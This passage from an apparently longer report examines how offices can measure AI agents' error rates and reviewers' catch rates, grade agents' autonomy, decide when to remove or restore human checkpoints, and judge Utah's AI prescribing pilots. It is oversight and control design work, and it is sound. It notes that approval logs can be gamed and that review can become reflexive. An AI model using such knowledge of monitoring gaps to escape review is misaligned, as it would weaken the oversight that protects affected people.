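An earlier version of the design partly addressed this problem. In *Insights from Designing Agentic AI for an Improved Natural Language Processing*, Safin and Balta proposed a quick filter followed by a language model that ranks the remaining programmes. Programmes that the filter had removed but that might still be relevant appeared at the end of the results, where an applicant could still find them. The later paper describes no such list for programmes that a rule clearly excludes. Neither paper reports how often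 the matches were right.

Write staging with a checkpoint for each rule would be a better remedy, and it would take less work than it seems. If there are 3,000 programmes and a person needs ten minutes to compare each rule with the original text, checking them all takes 500 hours, the same as checking 10,000 letters at three minutes each. But there are new letters to check every month, whereas a rule needs rechecking only when its programme changes. The organisation could start with the programmes that exclude the most applicants. Designers tend to review the step that users see, but in this system the hidden stage needs review more.

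### Why approval before launch is not enough

Public bodies usually approve a digital project once and return to it when something changes. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025), in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, interviewed six German officials from federal, state and municipal agencies about this process. Separate units for data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility hold a veto. Project teams consult them at particular points, such as when they start a project, use a new kind of data, move to a new stage of deployment or add a feature. Agencies generally don't treat oversight as a continuing task after approval. Some interviewees described the relationship between teams and these units as adversarial, and said teams scale back their plans before showing them to the units.

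Schmitz and colleagues argue that agents fit this pattern badly because they produce too many events. An agent that crosses departmental boundaries and acts all day would need constant exchanges between the people who use it and the units that approve it, and those exchanges are already too burdensome. Some important changes to the document sorter might also trigger no exchange at all. Suppose the data protection officer approved it while an expert still reviewed every email. A later cut in the confidence threshold from 0.95 to 0.90 involves no new project, data or feature, so the officer might never hear of it, even though hundreds more items a month would go out unread. The error rate can also change without any decision, for instance when a new law brings in letters unlike any in the classifiers' training data.

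Schmitz and colleagues want the departments that use an agent to do much of the daily oversight, while central units keep tasks such as testing before launch and occasional audits. Staff would need displays in their own terms, because a team leader learns more from "Twelve letters came back from the permits unit this week" than from a classifier's technical score. Technical teams would have separate tools. The designs should also allow for old systems that record only part of what happens. For example, if a clerk corrects the sorter's mistake by taking a printed letter to the right office, the log will still show a successful delivery.

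The weak point of this proposal is staff time. The same interviewees said that employees already have heavy workloads and see supervising imperfect software as a burden, and the veterans' mail audit shows what can happen when an office assigns checks without the means to do them. The study is also small, with only six officials, all of whom had taken a course that the first author coordinated. Their agencies mostly handled AI through procedures written for ordinary software, so the argument about agents is largely a forecast.

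It is still plausible, and it applies more to an agent's autonomy than to its agency. An officer can expect an approved fence to work the same way next year unless someone edits it. But approving dispatch without review means relying on an error rate, which the officer would need to check again whenever the mail, the classifiers or the threshold changes.

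## Testing a configuration and loosening oversight in stages

An office that wants to drop a checkpoint, as Safin and Balta's designers did, needs to know how often its own agent makes mistakes and how many its reviewers notice. A vendor's accuracy figure isn't enough, because the agent's accuracy also depends on the office's tools, instructions and mail. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard file of evidence for each deployment, meaning one model version with its own tools, access rights, settings and accountable owner. Mike Hsu is a former acting head of the US agency that supervises national banks.

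### What to measure

| Measure | How the office can get it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate by case type | Clerks sort a random sample without seeing the agent's choice | One type of letter goes wrong far more often than the rest |
| Catch rate | Managers plant known errors among the agent's proposals | Reviewers approve many of them |
| Approval time | The software logs when a case opens and closes | Approvals take less time than reading the letter |
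| Edit and rejection rates | The software logs what reviewers change | Reviewers change almost nothing, although the sample contains errors |
| Missed escalations | An expert checks a random sample of items that the agent sent without asking | Errors have high confidence scores |
| Cost of recovery | Staff record the hours, delay and losses for each known error | Corrections depend on one person or an untested backup |

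The clerks in the first row should not see the agent's choice, because any error they missed would not be counted. If they sort the letters independently, an expert only has to settle the disagreements. This adds little work before launch, because staff are already sorting the mail and the agent can run alongside them without sending anything.

Breaking errors down by case type can show that a checkpoint is ready to be removed for only some cases. Suppose the agent gets 20 of 1,000 sampled letters wrong, and eight of those errors are among the 40 letters with an urgent deadline. The overall error rate is 2%, but it is 20% for urgent letters and 1.25% for the others. The office might then stop reviewing ordinary letters and keep reviewing urgent ones.

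Estimating a catch rate requires a reasonable number of planted errors. If reviewers catch 40 of 50, the estimate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 66% to 90%.

### Showing that approval is real

Hsu and colleagues use five tiers of autonomy, T0 to T4. At T2, a person approves every material action and can see exactly what it will affect. At T3, the agent handles the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard. An agent qualifies for T2 only if the logs show that reviewers take time over approvals and sometimes edit or reject proposals. If reviewers approve by reflex, the agent counts as T3, even if its settings require approval.

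This is a better test than reading the settings, but the logs can be ambiguous. A clerk who approves 99% of emails within ten seconds may be careless, or the emails may be easy and the agent nearly always right. Managers can distinguish the two by planting errors and checking whether the clerk catches them. Planted errors are also harder to game than approval times, since a clerk who knows that managers track the times can leave each email open for three minutes. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet established which log patterns indicate careful review. Their paper is a working draft and has no results from real deployments.

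For an agent that escalates, they would measure whether it hands over the right cases, how long a person takes to respond and then to gain competent control, and what the agent does in the meantime. At T4, nobody approves actions as they happen, so the evidence has to show that the system can stop safely and limit the damage. They argue that a well-tested T4 system may be safer than a T3 system whose human backup is unreliable.

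The file also records who produced the evidence. An organisation can report its own settings, test them itself or have an independent assessor test them. The overall grade is the lowest grade for any part, so an independent test of the tools can't raise it if a claim about human approval is untested.

### Finding the least help an agent needs

Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation" to find out how much autonomy an agent can handle. The evaluator sets a pass mark, such as sending 98% of letters to the right unit, and runs the agent on a set of tasks with no human help. If the agent passes, the evaluator grades it at level 5. If it fails, a standby user approves or rejects its actions in the next round, as at level 4. If it fails again, the user gives feedback and direction, as at level 3, and so on until the agent passes.

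For example, the mail sorter might score 94% alone, 97% with an approver and 99% when a clerk answers its questions about doubtful letters, which would make it a level 3 agent for this task. Grading an agent at level 1 takes five rounds of testing, so Feng and colleagues suggest starting at the expected level and moving up or down from there.

The method doesn't fit well with the paper's definition of autonomy as a design choice separate from capability. An agent that asks before sending every email could still pass the first round without getting an answer, and so be graded level 5. The result is more useful as an estimate of the highest level of autonomy an office could justify for those tasks. Even that estimate may be too high, because the standby user in a test is probably more attentive than a clerk at the end of a shift.

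The evaluation could support what Feng and colleagues call an autonomy certificate, a digital document that states the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. The developer would submit the agent with an "autonomy case", evidence that it operates at a certain level and no higher. A government agency, a non-profit or a company would run private tests before issuing the certificate. A new tool or environment could invalidate the certificate, though renewal might be faster after minor updates.

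A certificate could show whether an agent reliably stops for approval, but the certifier can't see whether an office's clerks read what they approve. For this reason, Hsu and colleagues consider an organisation's own approval logs indispensable, even when an outsider does the testing. Limiting an agent's autonomy doesn't necessarily limit harm either. Feng and colleagues note that a level 4 agent may be about as risky as a level 5 agent if a single approval lets it do the same thing. Certifiers that depend on developers' fees might also be reluctant to fail those developers' agents. Feng and colleagues have not yet tested either the evaluation or the certificates they propose.

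### How many clean cases are enough

Suppose an agent makes no errors in n cases. If its true error rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. An agent with an error rate above 3% would have less than a 5% chance of completing 100 cases without an error. An error-free result doesn't rule out error rates up to about 3%.

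This assumes that reviewers notice every error. If they notice only half, an agent with a 6% error rate appears to have a 3% rate, so the bound doubles. The last column uses the 13.6% catch rate from Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers.

| Cases with no error noticed | Reviewers notice all errors | They notice half | They notice 13.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 6% | 22% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1.2% | 4.4% |
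| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.7% |

Finding one error raises the bound from about 3/n to 4.7/n, so an office that finds one error in 100 cases can rule out only rates above about 4.7%. The cases also have to resemble future work. Five hundred copies of the same form letter provide much less evidence than 500 varied letters.

The office should set the number of cases and the pass mark before testing starts. An agent with a 2% error rate has a 13% chance of getting through 100 cases without an error. If the office restarts the test after each failure, the agent has a 35% chance of passing within three attempts.

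The earlier break-even test for review compares the losses that a check prevents with its cost. Combining it with the 3/n bound gives the number of clean cases that would justify dropping a checkpoint on cost grounds:

Clean cases needed = 3 × loss per error ÷ cost of one check

If each check costs 1.50 euros, the office needs 120 clean cases when an error costs 60 euros, 400 when it costs 200 euros, and 10,000 when it costs 5,000 euros. The reviewers' catch rate doesn't change these numbers, because poor reviewers make both the test and the checkpoint less valuable.

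This calculation can justify dropping a useless checkpoint, but it doesn't show that the agent is safe or override a legal requirement to keep the checkpoint.

### Rare and severe errors

Clean cases provide little evidence about rare, severe errors. If one letter in 10,000 leads to a serious disclosure, a test of 500 letters has a 95% chance of containing none. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000, the office would need 30,000 letters without such an error. Checking them at three minutes each would take 1,500 hours, and reviewers would have to notice every disclosure.

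Other kinds of evidence are more practical. Testers can call the dispatch tool directly with an outside address or another resident's letter and check that it rejects the request. Because the tool's rules are fixed, testers can learn more from a few dozen well-chosen requests than from months of ordinary mail. The office can also collect 300 old letters with health details for testing instead of waiting for new ones. Staff can rehearse recovering from a wrong entry. Close calls and incidents at other organisations may reveal dangers that nobody thought to test for.

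Hsu and colleagues handle severe errors with "floors", conditions that an agent must meet whatever its average score. Their example floors for an agent that reviews suspicious transactions include never inventing facts in its reports and never trying to contact a customer. The organisation can't issue the profile if there is a single failure.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) applies a similar idea to the choice of controls. Users score an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including reversibility, data sensitivity and the number of people it could harm. A score of 3 on any dimension, or level 5 autonomy on Feng and colleagues' scale, puts the agent in the highest of three tiers. Low-risk agents need basic controls such as documentation and audit logs. Medium-risk agents also need controls such as an off switch and closer monitoring.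 High-risk agents need measures such as outside validation and continuous monitoring, and perhaps board approval.

The framework also calculates an average score, but the average never changes the tier, which depends almost entirely on the highest score. An average of 1.5 or more, the threshold for medium risk, requires at least one score of 2 or 3, which already rules out the low tier.

Liu and colleagues anticipate the objection that this is too restrictive and could discourage useful products, and reply that flagging a danger early lets developers build protection around it. That is reasonable for severe risks, but a mail sorter that reads health details would be in the top tier with or without a checkpoint. An office can use the tier to decide how much evidence to demand, but not to judge when it has enough.

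The paper acknowledges that scores can also vary between users. In its own example, agents that carry out payments score 1 for "action authority", although the rubric gives a 3 for full authority to execute transactions. This puts a typical payment agent in the medium tier, below a tool that only advises people but handles regulated data.

### Utah's acne prescriptions

*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Utah has approved an AI from Nolla Health to write initial prescriptions for acne, from $4.99 a month. The one-year pilot began on 5 October 2026. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, patients enter basic health information and upload photos of their face in different lighting, and the system analyses the photos and recommends a treatment. Patients then have weekly check-ins, and those who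 don't improve go to a clinician.

| Stage | Patients | What physicians do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Approve each prescription before it goes out |
| 2 | Up to about the 500th or 600th | Review prescriptions daily, after the system has issued them |
| 3 | Later patients | Review a sample each week |

Accounts differ on whether the second stage ends with the 500th patient or covers about 500 more patients. The system moves from level 4 to roughly level 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale after the first 100 patients.

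The AI system's agency stays narrow throughout the Utah pilot. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the system can choose only from preapproved treatments. It serves only adults and can't prescribe oral drugs or treat severe acne.

The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) adds legal limits. It relaxes state rules only for the service in Nolla's proposal, and any change to the proposal needs signed written approval from all parties. Nolla can't use its terms of service to exclude its liability for harm the system's output causes. The state can also have outside auditors examine patient data with the names removed. The agreement states that it isn't an endorsement.

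If physicians find no errors in the first 100 prescriptions, the upper bound on the error rate is 3%, or 6% if they notice only half of the errors. At a 3% error rate, about 15 of the next 500 patients would receive a wrong prescription before a physician reviewed it. Daily review limits how long each mistake lasts, but some patients may already have used the treatment. After 500 prescriptions with no errors found, the upper bound is 0.6%, or 1.2% if physicians notice only half of the errors.

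Clinicians will probably disagree with some of the system's early recommendations. Nolla told ASCO AI in Oncology that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in real cases. If they disagree with 4%, the chance of no disagreements in the first 100 cases is under 2%. A disagreement isn't necessarily an error, because two dermatologists may reasonably prefer different creams. The pilot therefore needs a definition of an error and a limit on how many are acceptable. The two news accounts define its stages by numbers of patients and mention no such limit. Without one, the system could advance to the next stage even after a poor result.

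Nolla also tested the system on more than 10,000 cases beforehand, far more than the first two stages will provide. Those tests might be strong evidence, depending on who judged the answers and whether they saw the system's recommendation first. Treating live patients adds information about side effects and whether the treatment worked, which a physician can't judge from the recommendation alone.

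The pilot's early stages can't establish the risk of rare harm. If a treatment seriously harmed one patient in 5,000, there would be a 90% chance that none of the first 500 patients would be seriously harmed. The restriction to preapproved skin treatments is therefore a more convincing safeguard than the number of cases without problems. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot also raises unresolved questions under federal law, including whether the system is a medical device that needs federal review.

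Nolla's medical adviser told KSL that he hopes to extend the service to patients aged 13 and over, and that the company is exploring birth control. Clean results for adults with acne would be weak evidence for either expansion. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, Michelle Mello warns that approval of one medical AI can quickly lead to a much larger role for AI than anyone first intended.

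Mello was discussing an earlier Utah pilot, in which Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions for about 190 drugs. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Launches Nation’s First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program* reports that physicians review the first 250 AI-generated renewals. If they find no errors, that gives an upper bound of 1.2% on the error rate for that mix of prescriptions, but a drug that appears only five times among the 250 has barely been tested.

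### When to tighten oversight again

A clean test applies only to the conditions it was run under. Shajari distinguishes whether evidence is valid from whether it still applies. For example, a careful test on last year's parking mail remains valid after the office adds housing letters, but it is no longer a good guide to the agent's current error rate.

| Trigger | Why the old evidence may not apply | First response |
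|---|---|---|
| A new model | It may fail on different letters, even if it is better on average | Run it on old letters, then restore the checkpoint for a fixed number of new ones |
| A new tool or wider access | An error may cost more | Test the tool's limits and stage its changes |
| A changed case mix | The old average gives too little weight to the new letters | Review every letter of the new type |
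| A serious incident | A control failed or the risk estimate was too low | Switch off the affected tool and reopen similar cases |

Hsu and colleagues would also invalidate a profile if an organisation removed an important control or changed which agents may delegate to each other. In their examples, a profile lasts one month at most, even if nothing changes. Monthly renewal is practical for an office with 10,000 letters, where testing 400 takes 20 hours of clerks' time. An office with 50 benefit decisions a month could only get the bound down to 6% before its evidence expired. For rare, high-stakes decisions, it may never have enough evidence to remove the checkpoint.

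Gradual changes need a numerical trigger. Suppose the office checks 200 random letters a week and expects errors in 1% of them, or two a week. It could restore the checkpoint whenever it finds six or more in a week. Chance would cause a false alarm about once in 60 weeks. If the error rate rose to 3%, the office would have a better than even chance of noticing in the first week and about an 80% chance within two weeks. Even one serious disclosure should trigger a response.

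An organization can sometimes tighten oversight without adding reviewers. Besides lowering the trading agent's limits, Shajari's system could restrict it to making recommendations, then restore its authority once new evidence supports that. The mail office could likewise have the sorter save drafts until staff can check them.

Someone also needs clear authority to order the change. Hooper Lundy (2026) reports that Utah's medical licensing board urged the state's AI office to suspend the Doctronic pilot in April 2026, arguing that the board was best placed to judge whether renewals met the standard of care. The AI office declined. If the two bodies had agreed in advance on what would justify a suspension and who would decide, they might still have disagreed, but they would have had a common test.

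Restoring a checkpoint also requires people who can still do the work. An office that moves all its sorting clerks elsewhere after a successful test may have nobody to review letters when a new model fails. If a few clerks sorted a random sample of letters each week without seeing the agent's choices, they would stay in practice, and the office would get the error rate it needs anyway.
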